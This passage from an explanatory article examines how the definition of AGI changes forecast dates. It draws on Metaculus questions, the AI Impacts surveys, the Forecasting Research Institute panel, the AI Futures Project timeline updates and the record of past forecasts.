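The limits haven't clearly taken effect yet. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks during its investigation at Anthropic. But a limit that arrives in 2029 would still have a large effect on a forecast for 2035, though none on one for 2027. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, noted that their forecast has compute and research staff growing more slowly in later years. This slower growth pushes the later dates in the forecast further out, so evidence that AGI is further away can also make its date less certain.

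### Same forecasters, different definitions

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus isolate the effect of a definition better than most comparisons. The site published detailed criteria for both in advance.

A "weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A "general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

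In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed a median of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second. The stronger definition therefore made the median date about four years later, although the two groups of forecasters weren't identical. The model-car requirement may explain much of the gap, since progress in robotics doesn't follow the trend in language models.

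The medians have also moved a lot while the criteria stayed the same, so looser definitions cannot explain the changes. In early 2022, the median for the weaker system was in the early 2040s. It fell to the late 2020s within months, after a run of impressive new models, and has stayed there. The median for the stronger system fell from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s.

Fixed criteria become outdated. Models mastered the exam questions long ago, so the forecast dates now depend on the remaining conditions, some of which depend on people as much as on AI. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and developers have little commercial reason to train a general model on a 1984 video game. The forecast date for the weaker system may have stopped getting closer partly because forecasters doubt that anyone will run the tests.

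In the AI Impacts surveys, a change in the question that looks smaller has a larger effect on the forecast date. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round, which took place in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. Researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

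The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation should be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Yet the survey answers differ by 56 years, a gap that no calculation from a compute trend would produce. The survey's organisers don't know the reason, though they suggest the definitions and wording may contribute. One possibility is that respondents think about research when they read "tasks", and about surgeons and priests when they read "occupations".

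The survey's estimate for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But different people answered each time, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can move simply because its members have changed. The organisers invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its sample.

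**The Forecasting Research Institute** uses one of the most demanding definitions. It runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
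- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The definition compares machines with how people performed in 2025, so the standard can't rise as people learn to work with AI. The cost limit could still delay the date when a system qualifies. If the cost of a given task falls fourfold a year, as in Genewein's example, a system that costs 80 times as much as a person would take two years to qualify.

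The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the year by which experts see a 50% chance to roughly 2057.

This strict definition of AGI explains part of the gap between the panel's dates and Metaculus's, but the panel also expected slower progress. Its median forecast was 2030 for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months, years before the panel's median date.

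Under a loose definition, forecasters can conclude that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By this definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but many of these researchers would have had to give a later date under the institute's definition.

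### What an automated coder has to do

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is one of the thresholds in his forecast, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

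He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the lower threshold accounts for roughly a third of the change.

He also shortened his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This change matters more, as a simple extrapolation shows. Suppose the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours.

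| Required horizon | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | Late 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | Autumn 2029 |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because his model allows progress to speed up. But if horizons doubled only every 20 months, in line with a fivefold slowdown in compute growth, his lower threshold would bring the date forward by more than two and a half years.

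Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, but he still defined an automated coder as a system that a company would choose over all its engineers. Nobody has a good way to work out the time horizon required. His co-author, Eli Lifland, kept a later forecast date. In discussing their difference, AI Futures Project mentions Kokotajlo's argument that an automated coder needs only to improve fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it faces. Lifland didn't feel he fully understood this argument, and he thought most of their disagreement came from intuition.

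By August, the team had decided that the time horizon was a poor threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

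Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The team's full model uses a threshold of 32, which would add less than four months. The method's main attraction is that forecasters can disagree about the threshold without changing the date much. Its weak point is the estimate of present uplift, which Kokotajlo thought might be as low as 1.04. Starting there would add nearly two years.

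The team's model also assumes Altman's claim. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. The update expresses doubts about this, saying that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Their forecasts are also harder to compare over time because, from August, the dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts hadn't been clear about this. The newer dates are therefore too early for anyone who expects governments to intervene.

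### The November forecasts

The team changed its forecast again after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The team also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

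A superhuman researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, yet its forecast date is now earlier than the one Kokotajlo gave for the coder in April. The earlier date therefore comes entirely from a faster expected pace. In August, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Some of the evidence for the new pace is weak. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they're right, the faster pace should end when budgets stop growing.

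Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Zvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The choice of tasks can move the date by more than a year. Naam estimates that AI systems have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's. Benchmark-based figures are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate, and longer if real work improves more slowly, as Naam believes. At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast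 was more like hours or days.

"AI that can do a year's work" could therefore describe a system that exists now or one that is many years away, depending on the kind of work and how often the system is allowed to fail.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

When forecasters have fixed their criteria in advance, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

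| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
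| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast missed by even more. He says he missed because he expected the fast progress after 2024 to slow down again and didn't appreciate what logarithmic progress looks like in test scores. Near the bottom of the curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be two points as well.

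The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't confirmed the proof, and Todd says this could take several years, so the forecast hasn't been shown to be wrong.

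These results over-represent the questions on which AI improves fastest, because forecasters who want clear criteria tend to choose tests with checkable answers. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now, and they were right.

Prominent people's public predictions have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had graded five by September. It counted four as wrong, including claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the most publicized ones. Still, the correct prediction was about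 an exam, while most of the wrong ones were about jobs or intelligence in general.

**AI 2027** is harder to grade because it is a story with many parts. Its forecasters put progress up to August at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they include. Their earlier estimate was about 65%. A critic writing in Second Thoughts objected that this average relied on benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that the speed-up in AI companies' research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One reply was that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both can be right, since the average depends on how much weight each measure gets. The speed of research is surely the more relevant measure for predicting when a superhuman researcher will arrive.

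Some forecasts can't be graded because they don't define what they predict. Lee's Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's list of nine predictions for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027", which it doesn't define. The report grades its predictions each year, most recently marking two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Benaich's rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

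Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn it into a claim that events could disprove. Its author thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true, and gives Anthropic some credit for making one at all, but wishes the company had also said what it expected to happen before then.

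### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AGI isn't an event that people can put a date on. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that reaching AGI would not suddenly change what AI systems are like or how they affect the world, so nobody would have a reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

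They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an obvious goal because nobody could doubt whether the bomb had exploded, and the bomb affected the war at once. They argue that AGI would be neither as easy to recognize nor as immediate in its effects. Ordinary engineering could improve OpenAI's o3 until it met several definitions of AGI, and it could even play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. But it would still fail at many real tasks, and it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training.

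Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to come slowly, because companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy. People care about AGI because of its effects, but they define it by what a system can do, and the two are only weakly connected. On this view, historians might be able to say when AGI arrived, but nobody could tell at the time.

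OpenAI's declaration of an "AGI era" in September 2026 somewhat supports them, because it didn't establish what Astra could do and ARC Prize immediately rejected the conclusion. The evidence for their claim about slow effects is more mixed. Output and employment have barely changed, as they would predict, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

The strongest reply is that a superhuman AI researcher could speed up AI progress inside one company before any other business had adopted it, so decades of slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay the effect. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do, which avoids arguments about the meaning of intelligence. Outsiders may not be able to observe that choice, though, because a company can keep its engineers for legal or political reasons after it stops needing them.

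Zvi similarly argues that no exact moment will mark AI taking over its own development, but that people can still usefully talk about a stage at which this has clearly begun. This addresses the complaint about sharp boundaries, since we also give rough dates for industrialisation, but not the claim that capability leads only slowly to effects in the wider world.

Both sides could agree to forecast specific events. Zvi lists several that people confuse when they talk about timelines, including the first system with a given ability, the first large physical effect, the point when human decisions stop mattering, and a visible takeover by AI. A single date for "superintelligence" doesn't show whether these events are months or decades apart, so a forecaster could give each its own date.

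Forecasters can also predict AI's effects rather than the arrival of a particular system. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it would reach the top level, alongside the rise of humans. These forecasts don't require a definition of AGI, but people will still have to agree in 2040 on how much has changed.
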